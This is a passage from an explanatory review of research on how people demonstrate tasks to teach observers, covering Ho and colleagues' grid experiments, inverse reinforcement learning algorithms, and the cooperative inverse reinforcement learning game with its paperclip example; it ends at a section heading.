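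If the player gets back by simply reversing the step, the learner may take this as equally strong evidence for Y, and the two steps cancel out. Looping works when there is a way back that reveals little about the goal. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the return journey is only 1.25 times as likely under Y as under X. Each loop then multiplies the odds in favour of X by 4 / 1.25, or 3.2. An undecided learner becomes 76% confident in X after one loop, 91% after two and 97% after three.

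Looping depends on a small penalty per step for two reasons. First, a real demonstrator incurs the penalty for the extra steps, though the formula doesn't include it. Second, the penalty affects what the learner expects from someone who is only doing the task. In the noisily efficient model, mistakes with small penalties are common, so a few wasted steps are plausible whatever the goal is. If every step carried a large penalty, a noisily efficient player would hardly ever walk in a circle. The probability of such a trajectory could then fall below the minimum under every goal, which would remove it from the list of candidates.

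In this experiment, as the paper describes it, neither group's bonus depended on the length of the route, so looping would have taken people only a little extra time and effort. But the evidence for looping is weaker than the evidence for clear routes. The appendix proves only that a demonstrator will prefer the clearer of two efficient routes. A reviewer had also asked for a derivation of looping, but the published paper explains looping only in words and gives one example. It also doesn't report how often people looped on the three-goal grid, although people did loop in the second experiment, which used coloured tiles.

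Ranking a fixed list of trajectories is also an awkward way to model a demonstrator who repeats steps, because the list has to stop at some maximum length. In the 2018 model, the demonstrator instead plans each step using their position and what the learner currently believes. Ho and colleagues note that this can capture long, repetitive demonstrations directly. If the learner has become more confident by the time a player returns to a square, the player is in a new situation, so the model can explain why players repeat a step for a while and then move on.

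A human observer might not respond to loops as a literal learner does. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed that people recognise communication partly by noticing movements that make little sense as attempts to change the world, especially repetitive ones. Their results supported this in several kinds of task, and in communities with very different degrees of involvement in the market economy. If they are right, someone who sees a player circle near a goal will probably suspect that the player is communicating. That observer is then no longer the literal learner the model's demonstrator plans for, and one loop may convince them as well as three.

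## Showing which colours are safe

On the three-goal grid, a partner could learn the answer from the last square of the route, whatever path the player took. In their second experiment of 2016, Ho and colleagues gave every player the same yellow goal, so the last square provided no information. The demonstrator instead had to show which colours of tile were safe to walk on.

Reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (a loss of 2 points), independently of one another, which made eight possible reward functions. A tile's appearance did not show whether its colour was safe.

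Sixty people took part online, and the researchers analysed the results of 58. Everyone began as a learner. For each of the eight reward functions, they explored the grid while seeing the points they won and lost, then used what they had learned on a new layout without feedback. After that, 29 people in the Do group and 29 in the Show group each played one round with every reward function.

Both groups read which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. The Show group also read that another person would watch their moves without seeing the points, then use what the moves had taught them on a different grid. The demonstrator's bonus would include whatever that person won. On the three-goal grid, people in the Show group earned their bonus only through their partner, but here they had a reason to care about both the task and the lesson.

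### Why the partner needs a different grid

Suppose purple is dangerous, orange and blue are safe, and the shortest route to the goal crosses only orange. A partner who faced the same grid could copy this route and get full points without knowing anything about blue, so the demonstrator would have no reason to take a different one. If the partner's grid has a different layout, the route is useless to them, but the colours still mean the same thing. A demonstrator who wants the partner to do well then has a reason to step on blue to show that it is safe.

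Machines can use such general knowledge too, but MacGlashan and Littman noted in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015) that inferring an expert's intention may take much more computation than copying the expert's actions, because the machine then has to plan its own behaviour.

Ho and colleagues also see a connection with natural pedagogy, the theory that infants expect to learn something general when an adult addresses them. Adults have a lot of useful general knowledge that children lack, so a child who reasons about why an adult is demonstrating something should expect a general lesson. On this account, the infants' expectation could come from sensible assumptions about what adults want to teach.

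### How the demonstrations differed

A literal learner can work out that a colour is safe by seeing a player walk on it, but the strength of the evidence depends on what else the player could have done. If the only way forward is across blue, a player might cross it even if they lose two points for it. If there is an equally short way across white, a player has no reason to risk a dangerous colour, so stepping on blue is good evidence that it is safe. Danger is harder to show, because the player has to avoid a colour where someone who thought it was safe would have crossed it.

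The model of showing therefore predicts that people will visit several safe colours, stay on coloured tiles when they could use white ones, and sometimes go back and forth. The Show group did all three more than the Do group.

The researchers measured the variety of colours each player visited with entropy, which is zero if a player visits only one colour and rises as the player divides their visits more evenly among more colours. Entropy averaged 0.50 in the Show group and 0.39 in the Do group. Both averages are low partly because four of the eight reward functions have at most one safe colour, so the colours visited by a player who avoids danger hardly vary. After first reaching a coloured tile, people in the Show group spent 87% of their visits on coloured tiles, compared with 82% in the Do group. These differences are statistically significant but modest.

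The difference in repetition is much larger. People in the Show group often looped at the boundary between two safe colours, and they revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. The published test statistic, 2.82, doesn't match the standard errors, which imply a value of about 5.8, but the difference is significant either way. The standard errors also imply that people in the Show group varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 revisits. Some participants took more than 25 steps to reach the goal.

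The two groups did not differ detectably in the points they won, which is unsurprising because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose points. Showing took only time and effort, so the experiment can't establish how many points people would give up to make a lesson clear.

### Planning over the learner's beliefs

Ho and colleagues' first formula for showing works poorly when someone takes 25 steps, because it needs a list of possible trajectories, and that list grows very quickly as the trajectories get longer. Their 2018 model needs no such list. *Communication in Action* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021) develops that model.

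The 2016, 2018 and 2021 papers all analyse the same demonstrations of the coloured-tile task by 58 people, so their agreement about how people show colours is not a replication. The two later papers also share a new model and an experiment with observers.

In the newer model, the demonstrator keeps track of their position on the grid and of what a literal learner would currently believe. The learner begins by giving each of the eight reward functions a probability of 1/8 and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. So each action has two effects. It moves the player to another tile, and it moves the learner to another set of beliefs. The demonstrator values both:

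reward for a step = task reward + weight × (learner's belief in the true reward function after the step − the same belief before the step)

The demonstrator then plans ahead using this combined reward, as someone only doing the task would with the task reward. Better actions are again exponentially more likely, with a temperature that allows for mistakes. When the weight is zero, the demonstrator doesn't care what the learner believes, and the model becomes the ordinary model of doing. The framework also allows other goals, such as hiding one's intentions.

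Because the formula rewards changes in belief, the demonstrator can't gain points by confusing the learner and then correcting the confusion, since the loss cancels the gain. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward for teaching is the weight times the difference between the learner's final and initial beliefs. At a weight of 10, a learner who starts at 1/8 and becomes certain earns the demonstrator 8.75 points. Ho and colleagues used this weight in the simulations for their 2021 paper, which makes a complete lesson worth nearly as much as reaching the goal.

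A simplified example shows why such a demonstrator repeats a step and then stops. Suppose the learner already knows about orange and purple but thinks blue is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The demonstrator can step on a blue tile or a white one, and the two are equally good ways forward if blue is safe. At a temperature of 1, someone who is only doing the task would choose blue 50% of the time if it were safe and 12% of the time if it were dangerous. These numbers are the same as in the lawn example, so the learner would be 81% confident that blue is safe after one step on it, 95% after two and 99% after three.

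Now suppose every visit to blue delays reaching the goal, which loses the demonstrator half a point. The game had no such penalty, but the model makes later rewards count for less, which has a similar effect. The table shows how much each visit is worth to the demonstrator before subtracting the half point.

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the learner's belief | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
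| Value at a weight of 5 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Value at a weight of 2.5 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

With a weight of 5, the first two visits to blue are each worth more than half a point and the third is not, so a demonstrator who plans perfectly steps on blue twice and then heads for the goal. With a weight of 2.5, the same demonstrator steps on blue only once.

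Similar repetition appears when machines plan this way. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a simulation in which an agent crossed a grid while an observer could see only some of the cells. On its way to a goal on the left, the agent returned several times to the leftmost visible cell, which strengthened the observer's belief that it was heading for that goal, before finishing the route. It did this because its objective depended on the observer's beliefs, not because it was programmed to repeat itself.

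The weight has no correct value, since it expresses how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. Miura and Zilberstein (2020) found much the same trade-off for robots in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. A robot can make its plan more and more legible by giving up efficiency, so its designers nearly always have to choose a balance.

The calculation is hard because beliefs can take infinitely many values. Ho and colleagues therefore used a limited set of belief states that a learner might plausibly reach, and treated any other belief as the nearest one in the set. They present the model as a description of the problem a demonstrator has to solve, and leave open how people solve it.

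### Ruling out mere randomness

A person who wanders around the grid will also visit more colours and return to more tiles. The Show group's greater variety could therefore be simply a result of the instructions making people less efficient. This explanation is hard to rule out on the three-goal grid.

The coloured tiles allow a better test because the researchers could fit models to everything each person did. They fitted the model of doing and the model of planning over the learner's beliefs to each participant. Both models let the randomness of the participant's choices vary to fit the data. If people in the Show group were only acting more randomly, the model of doing could account for this with a higher temperature or more frequent random choices, and adding the learner's beliefs would hardly improve the fit.

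The more complex model always fits at least as well as the simpler one, because it includes the simpler one as a special case. To test whether its three extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance, the researchers used a likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the logarithm of how many times more probable the complex model makes the person's moves. If the extra parameters are useless, this statistic should average about 3 per person.

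The statistic averaged 3.5 in the Do group, close to what luck alone would produce, and 13.5 in the Show group. A value of 13.5 means that the model with the learner's beliefs made a person's moves about 850 times more probable. When the researchers shuffled the participants between the two groups 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one.

An earlier version of the test, from 2018, examined each reward function separately. The learner's beliefs significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group and for one of the eight in the Do group. One false positive would not be surprising in eight tests at the usual threshold.

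The estimates of how much weight people placed on teaching are less clear-cut. The best-fitting weight averaged 5.31 in the Show group and 2.55 in the Do group, a difference that is only just significant. Someone who is merely doing the task should have a weight of zero, but the model doesn't allow negative weights, so random errors can only push that person's estimate up. The first test also found no good evidence that a teaching weight is needed to explain the Do group's behaviour.

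These tests make it very unlikely that the Show group was being careless. They are weaker evidence about how people chose their routes, because the only alternative tested was a model of someone who ignores the learner. A demonstrator who followed a simple rule, such as "touch every safe colour and go back over it once", would produce many of the same routes without imagining the learner's beliefs at each step. This rule would also fit the Show group's routes better than the model of doing.

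### What human observers learned

To test whether the demonstrations taught anything, Ho and colleagues showed them to new participants. The 58 demonstrators had each played eight rounds, producing 464 demonstrations. Each observer watched one demonstration as an animation, judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They won or lost five cents for every answer.

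Half the observers were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe and which were dangerous. The other half were not told this. The researchers used both sets of instructions with both kinds of demonstration, so some observers believed the demonstrator was teaching them when the demonstrator was only doing the task. They assigned two observers to each combination of demonstration and instructions, for a total of about 1,850 observers.

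Watching a demonstration from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, and being told that the demonstration was a lesson multiplied them by 1.14. Both figures are increases in odds, although the papers describe them as increases in accuracy. Accuracy rises by less than the odds do. If observers would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the first effect would raise this to 78% and the second to 73%.

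So the demonstrator's choice of route mattered more than the observer's knowledge of why they chose it. The effect of that knowledge was barely statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3. Both effects were smaller than the differences between reward functions. Some sets of safe colours were much easier to work out than others, whoever demonstrated them, and a reward function one standard deviation easier than average multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5.

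Observers' confidence rose by 3.3 points out of 100 when the demonstrator was showing and by 3.6 points when they expected a lesson. Expecting a lesson improved their accuracy much less than the better demonstration did.

In theory, expecting a lesson should help learners mainly when the demonstrator is trying to teach. A pragmatic learner who watches someone just doing the task may read too much into the colours that person happened to avoid. The researchers did not detect a difference in how much the expectation helped in the two cases, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

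The instructions may have made little difference partly because observers could recognise a lesson without them. Ho and colleagues tested this with a model of an observer who doesn't know whether the demonstrator is teaching and infers it from the moves. The model learned more from the Show group's demonstrations and also rated them as more likely to be deliberate lessons.

Research on gestures suggests that people make similar judgements. In *Communicating through Acting* (2025), Gong, Jiang and colleagues showed 30 students short videos of an actor making everyday movements, such as twisting a puzzle cube. The students rated how communicative each video seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The same movements scored 4.2 when the actor held the object, 5.3 when it lay untouched within reach, and 3.9 when no object was in sight. An action thus seemed most communicative when its practical purpose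 was recognisable but the actor was not achieving it properly.

This complicates Royka and colleagues' finding that people see communication in movements with no outside goal. If the lack of a practical goal were all that mattered, the version without an object would have scored highest. A player who circles on blue tiles and then walks to the yellow goal resembles the middle case, because the goal is obvious but the route is odd.

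Other studies have tested whether computer-planned demonstrations are useful to people when the computer takes an observer's beliefs into account. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), researchers animated a robot that was meant to be helping, hindering or indifferent to another character in a kitchen. An average of 73% of viewers recognised that the robot was helping when the computer planned its movements around what viewers would infer, compared with 6% when the computer planned only for the robot's own goals. In the plans based only on its goals, the robot often had no contact with the other character, so viewers concluded that it was indifferent.

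The benefit can depend on how difficult the test is. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot choose demonstrations that would differ most from what a person currently expected of it. People predicted the robot's behaviour better in difficult tests, but worse in easy ones, than when it chose demonstrations in a simpler way.

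### What a standard algorithm learned

The human observers might have benefited from showing because people are used to being taught. In 2016, Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (MLIRL), an algorithm with no model of teaching. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced MLIRL.

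MLIRL starts with random values for how good or bad each feature of the environment is, such as each colour of tile. It calculates how a noisily efficient demonstrator with these rewards would behave, and how probable the demonstrations it received would therefore be. It then adjusts the values slightly to make the demonstrations more probable, and repeats the process many times. The result is a single number for each colour. The literal learner in the model of showing has a simpler task, because it only has to choose among eight reward functions.

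MLIRL came closer to the true rewards when it learned from the Show group than from the Do group. It also learned better from simulated showing than from simulated doing. Ho and colleagues graph the average distance between the learned and true rewards but don't report a statistical test for these results.

An example from Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggests why showing might help. They gave MLIRL one route across a grid with puddles. The route was as short as possible and avoided the puddles, but many other routes were equally short, so the demonstrator might have missed the puddles by chance. MLIRL still assigned puddles a lower reward than dry ground, because this made the observed route more probable. Similarly, if a player takes an efficient route over orange and never touches blue, MLIRL may infer that blue is bad even if it is safe. A demonstrator prevents this mistake by deliberately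 visiting blue.

But Ho and colleagues also made the task easier by not allowing MLIRL to give any colour a reward above zero, so it could conclude only that a colour was harmless or bad. Without this restriction, the algorithm might infer that a player who circles on blue tiles enjoys being there, and learn to do the same. The human observers had similar help, because they could answer only "safe" or "dangerous". The result therefore shows that an ordinary IRL algorithm can benefit from showing when only the goal could be worth seeking for its own sake, but leaves open what happens when other things could be too.

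Later work adds little direct evidence on this point. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a 2021 review by Ho and Griffiths, presents the MLIRL result again using the original data. Milli and Dragan tested literal and pragmatic robots on the same human demonstrations in 2019.

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) developed a method for finding the smallest set of demonstrations that identifies a reward function as precisely as behaviour can. They then designed an IRL algorithm for learners that receive such informative demonstrations, and it learned from them more efficiently than a standard algorithm. This supports the idea that informative demonstrations are valuable to machines, but the result comes from an algorithm built to exploit them.

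Newer evidence from robot arms suggests the opposite for a different type of learner. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) simulated demonstrations that all completed the task but varied in path, timing or contact angle. This variation lowered the success rate of robots trained on them by an average of 70 percentage points. Those robots learned a policy from the demonstrations, so a detour that would show an IRL algorithm which tiles are safe could just add inconsistency to the movements they learn to reproduce.

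## Taking risks to show how something works

The coloured tiles had no visible effect on the player, so a partner could learn about them only by working out why someone had chosen to walk on them. When a person demonstrates a tool, the learner can also watch what the tool does. Ho and colleagues give the example of a can opener so poor that it breaks some of the cans. Someone who watches only the results might decide that it isn't for opening cans. The demonstrator can still show how they expect it to work by exaggerating the movements that ought to open a can.

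Their 2021 paper reports two experiments on teaching of this kind, with new participants and a game in which the tool often fails.

### The jumper game

Players started at the bottom of a grid and had to reach a yellow tile worth 50 points. They lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile to the one beyond. This happened three-quarters of the time in rounds with strong jumpers and a quarter of the time in rounds with weak ones. When a jumper failed, the player moved one tile as usual.

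Eighty people took part online. They first played 16 practice rounds in which they had to find out whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The researchers laid out the practice grids so that nobody could try a jumper without some risk of landing on red. In the main rounds, everyone knew the answer from the instructions. The 39 people in the Do group simply played. The 41 people in the Show group read that a partner would watch their moves and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. They would win 50 points if the partner was right and lose 50 if not.

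In the coloured-tile game, extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. In this task, a demonstrator could lose points by taking a detour or a risk, but a right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one. A jump that lost 2.5 points on average would therefore make up for that loss if it raised the partner's chance of answering correctly by 2.5 percentage points.

### What a failed jump can teach

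Suppose a player is on a jumper, with a red tile directly ahead and a white one beyond it. If the jumper is strong, the player lands on red a quarter of the time, so attempting the jump loses 2.5 points on average. If it is weak, the player lands on red three-quarters of the time, and the average loss is 7.5 points. Someone who attempts the jump probably believes the jumpers are strong. The attempt reveals this belief even if the player lands on red.

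How much a jump reveals depends on what else the player could have done. Suppose the only other route goes around the red tile and takes three more steps than a successful jump. Ignoring the extra step needed after a failed jump, jumping is half a point better than walking around if the jumpers are strong and 4.5 points worse if they are weak. In the noisily efficient model, at a temperature of 1, a player who is only doing the task would jump 62% of the time with strong jumpers and 1.1% of the time with weak ones. For a learner who was undecided at the start, the decision to jump makes the odds about 57 to 1 that the jumpers are strong. If the jump then fails, the odds drop to about 19 to 1, because failure is three times as likely with weak jumpers. The learner is still 95% sure that the jumpers are strong.

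The literal learner in Ho and colleagues' model combines both kinds of evidence:

belief after the step ∝ belief before the step × P(action | jumper type) × P(result | action, jumper type)

The researchers also built a reduced version of this learner, which they call "lesioned", by leaving out P(action | jumper type). The reduced learner can learn from how often the jumpers work, but not from a player's choice to use one. The table gives each learner's confidence, after one attempt in the example above, that the jumpers are strong.

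| | Jump succeeds | Jump fails |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner, temperature 1 | 99% | 95% |
| Literal learner, temperature 5 | 84% | 38% |
| Reduced learner | 75% | 25% |

After a failure, the literal learner in the first row and the reduced learner reach opposite conclusions. The literal learner in the middle row expects the player to be careless. Careless players often take bad risks, so the attempt is weak evidence of what they believe, and this learner gives more weight to the failure.

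A risky demonstration therefore depends on the learner expecting other people to avoid danger. Adults seem to expect this. In *Look before you leap*, Liu found that they expected others to dislike hazards such as deep trenches, to minimise danger and to weigh it against the reward.

Taking a risk can also show that jumpers are weak. If the tile directly ahead is white and the one beyond it is red, trying to move forward instead loses an average of 2.5 points with weak jumpers and 7.5 with strong ones. A player who tries to move forward there probably believes the jumpers are weak.

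### Evidence about the world or about beliefs

On one account of showing, demonstrators supply evidence about the world. To teach someone about jumpers, they use them repeatedly so that the learner can see how often they work. A learner who goes with the majority of the results would be right 75% of the time after one jump and 84% after three. The colour of the tile underneath doesn't affect this evidence, so a demonstrator has no reason to jump over red if a safe jump is within reach.

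On the other account, demonstrators also reveal their beliefs and intentions, and rely on the learner to reason about them. Jumping over red then shows that the jumpers are strong better than jumping over white does, because someone who thought the jumpers were weak would avoid red.

These accounts could not be told apart with the coloured tiles, because a step onto blue had the same visible result whether blue was safe or dangerous. The reduced learner would have learned nothing from any demonstration. The accounts do predict different behaviour in the jumper game. Ho and colleagues simulated one demonstrator who planned around the literal learner's beliefs and another who planned around the reduced learner's. Both jumped more often than a simulated player who was only doing the task, but only the demonstrator planning for the literal learner took more risky jumps.

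Ho and colleagues relate communicative demonstrations to costly signals, such as driving an expensive car to convey one's income. Signals are usually costly so that people who would benefit from faking them can't. The players in this game had no reason to mislead their partners, since they won points when the partner was right. The possible loss helped them by making their choice easier to interpret.

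### How people used the jumpers

People in the Show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than people in the Do group. Their jumps were also more likely to be risky, which the researchers defined as having any chance of ending on red. The odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high in the Show group. For example, if one in five jumps in the Do group were risky, about two in five would be risky in the Show group. Both differences are statistically significant.

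The second result matters most for separating the two accounts, because people who only wanted to provide more examples would have made more jumps of every kind, or favoured the safe ones. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the simulations based on the literal learner helped predict people's risky jumps after accounting for those based on the reduced learner. They conclude that only the full model predicts how people teach others about the jumpers, and regard risky jumping as strong evidence that demonstrators plan around what an observer will infer from their choices.

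A simpler possible explanation is that people in the Show group just repeated for their partners what had worked for themselves in practice, without considering what a partner would infer from the danger. Everyone had learned about jumpers by taking risks, because the practice grids offered no other way to test them. The Do group had the same practice but no reason to repeat those risks. A version of the experiment with safe jumpers in the practice rounds would help rule out this explanation.

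The researchers also fitted their models to each person's moves, as they had with the coloured tiles. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much the fit improves when the model includes planning over an observer's beliefs, averaged 32 per person in the Show group and 4.5 in the Do group. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of people between the groups produced a difference this large.

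However, even the better model left much of the Show group's behaviour with the jumpers unexplained. In its best fit, 18% of the Show group's choices counted as random, compared with 3% of the Do group's. With the coloured tiles, the figures were 5% and 4%. Some of the unexplained behaviour may have been teaching of a kind the model doesn't include.

The Do group's result is also hard to explain with the theory. These people had no partner to teach, but according to the paper, the model with an observer's beliefs fitted them significantly better than the model of plain doing. They may have kept testing the jumpers out of habit after the practice rounds, which would produce some of the same moves as teaching.

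But the result may also come from miscounting parameters. The improvement expected by chance depends on how many extra parameters the fuller model has. The main text uses three per person, and the supplementary material uses four. Four seems right, because the full model has seven parameters and the model of doing uses only three of them. With four, chance would produce an average statistic of about 4 per person, close to the Do group's 4.5, and an improvement at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. The Show group's 32 is far above chance with either number.

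### What observers learned about the jumpers

Ho and colleagues then recruited 320 observers. Each watched all 16 rounds played by one demonstrator and judged after every round whether the jumpers were strong or weak, winning or losing five cents each time. As in the coloured-tile experiment, half the observers read that the demonstration was a lesson.

Observers learned more from the Show group. According to the preprint, showing made observers 2.31 times more correct, but the coefficient printed beside this figure, 0.90, corresponds to multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 2.46. The discrepancy hardly matters, because if observers would otherwise be right 60% of the time, multiplying the odds by 2.31 would raise this to 78%, and by 2.46 to 79%. Either effect is larger than the one for the coloured tiles, where showing multiplied the odds by 1.5. The researchers found no effect of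 showing on observers' confidence, though they had found one with the coloured tiles.

This improvement doesn't establish that observers reasoned about the demonstrators' beliefs, because the Show group also made more jumps, and an observer who only counted successes and failures would have learned more from them too. Rounds in which a risky jump failed would be a better test, because the literal and reduced learners can reach opposite conclusions in them. If observers answered "strong" after seeing such a failure, they must have considered why the player took the risk. Ho and colleagues don't separate these rounds from the others in their analysis of the observers.

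Telling observers that the demonstration was a lesson had no detectable effect on their accuracy or confidence, whereas with the coloured tiles it had slightly improved both. Ho and colleagues suggest that this was because observers had only two possibilities to consider instead of eight, and because the difference between the Show and Do demonstrations may have mattered so much that the instructions could add little.

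The first reason is plausible, since a pragmatic learner gains by ruling out whatever a good teacher would have shown differently, and with only two possibilities there is less to rule out. The second applies best to the Show group's demonstrations, because if most observers already got those right, the instructions could not improve their answers much. The Do group's demonstrations left more room for improvement, but those players weren't teaching, so expecting a lesson from them should not have helped. It is less likely that observers were unable to interpret actions as communication, because Bohn and Frank found that adults drew pragmatic inferences from communicative actions without words.

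The experiments also differed in how many demonstrations each observer saw, which may matter more. With the coloured tiles, each observer saw only one. Here they watched the same person play 16 rounds, which gave them many more chances to recognise a lesson without being told. The simulated learner that has to infer whether a player is teaching also distinguished the two groups more clearly here. Its estimate of the probability of teaching was 17 percentage points higher for the Show group than for the Do group, compared with a 9-point difference for the coloured tiles.

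The two experiments may not disagree, because the estimate for the jumpers is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 19% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to a 20% increase, a range that includes the 14% increase found with the coloured tiles.

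## A game in which the efficient demonstration is not the best one

People in the jumper game had a reason to teach because they won 50 points if their partner answered correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with no such bonus. A human and a robot always receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Teaching is worthwhile whenever it helps the robot earn more for both of them.

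An ordinary IRL robot that watches someone in the morning might infer that coffee is valuable. If it adopted this reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, the robot's objective is the human's reward, so it would bring the human coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot, because it wouldn't learn where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate too long.

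### The rules of the game

The game consists of these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible situations, or states |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions available to the human and to the robot |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, stays the same throughout, and only the human sees it |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive |
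| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count |

At each step, the players see the state and each other's actions. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ), summed over all steps t

The robot's beliefs do not appear in this formula, so they matter only through their effect on what the robot does later. In Ho and colleagues' model of showing, the demonstrator values the learner's beliefs directly, with a weight that has no correct value. In this game, a lesson is worth exactly the extra reward the robot earns because of it, so the human has no reason to teach a distinction that wouldn't change the robot's behaviour.

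### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a two-turn game. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

An efficient human who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. Making one of each is equally good only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot assumes that the human is efficient and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The researchers show that the robot should act as if θ were equal to this average. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes the staples.

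This is a bad result for a human with θ at 0.49, who hardly cares which item the robot makes and would prefer the larger total of 100. Making two staples earns this human 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9. Making one of each earns the human 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then concludes that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each. Those add 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

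Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains at which values of θ the human should switch. Counting both turns, the human is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ respectively. The first two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and the last two at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, the human should make one of each.

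| θ | Total after two staples | Total after one of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 64.4 | 51 |
| 0.44 | 51.5 | 51 |
| 0.45 | 50.6 | 51 |
| 0.49 | 46.9 | 51 |

If the robot learns that the human follows this new rule, two staples imply an average θ of about 0.22, and one of each implies an average of 0.5. The robot's best responses therefore stay the same, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

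The human still doesn't teach the robot everything. A robot that knew θ would start making 50 of each at θ = 4/9, slightly below 41/92. At θ = 0.445, between the two, the human would lose 0.11 by making one of each and would improve the robot's output by only 0.05.

The average benefit in this example is small. About 11% of the possible values of θ fall between the thresholds, and within that range the pair gains 2.5 on average. Over all values of θ, this raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3.

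### The theorem about expert demonstration

The example is enough to prove a theorem, however. Let πᴱ be the policy of an expert who demonstrates efficiently without considering the robot, and let br(π) be the other player's best response to a policy π. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there are games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The inner br is the robot's best response to an efficient expert, which is to use IRL and then act on the average of its beliefs. The outer br is the human's best response to that robot. In the office-supplies game, this means making one of each item for a range of θ values, which an efficient expert wouldn't do. Efficient demonstration can't be part of the best pair of policies in that game, because even when the robot responds to it as well as possible, the human can do better by demonstrating differently.

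The theorem doesn't rule out efficient demonstration in every game. If θ could only be 0.1 or 0.9, two staples would give the robot all the information it needed. But in the example, the human has a reason to deviate even though the robot assumes every demonstration is efficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn quickly, even if its algorithm assumes otherwise. In the coloured-tile experiment, published the same year, people did deviate in this way.

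### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid to see how much teaching could help in a larger problem. The simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot then started again from a random square and moved by itself. The reward on each square depended on the square's distance from several points, each with a weight between −1 and 1. The robot knew where the points were but not their weights.

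The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the noisily efficient model to whole routes. The algorithm summarises a route by its feature counts, which here measure the time spent near each point. It then searches for weights under which a noisily efficient person's routes would have the same feature counts on average.

A human who knows this can choose a route with suitable feature counts. The researchers first calculated φ(θ), the average counts that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. The simulated teacher then took the route with the highest value of

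reward of the route − η × (distance between the route's feature counts and φ(θ))²

The number η (eta) sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative. The researchers tuned it before the experiment.

In one of their examples, the map has two areas of high reward. An efficient human goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. But a noisily efficient person would sometimes go to the other area, so the average counts include time in both. The teacher therefore visits both in a single trip. This helps because the robot may later start closer to the area an efficient human would ignore.

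The researchers generated 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration with each. They measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it loses by acting on the weights it inferred instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

| | Efficient demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with 3 points | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret with 10 points | 16.1 | 4.3 |
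| Error in the inferred rewards with 3 points | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Error in the inferred rewards with 10 points | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 98% with 3 points and by 73% with 10. With 10 points, the robot's estimate of the rewards was still almost as inaccurate as before, but the remaining errors evidently had less effect on where it should go. These figures cover only the robot's half of the game, so they exclude any reward the human gave up while teaching.

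The benefit also depended on how efficient the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many sets of weights that have the same best route. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour.

The human in this experiment was a program that knew the true weights and the robot's learning algorithm exactly. The results therefore indicate how much a perfectly informed teacher could gain, but a real person might gain much less.

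### Finding the best pair of policies

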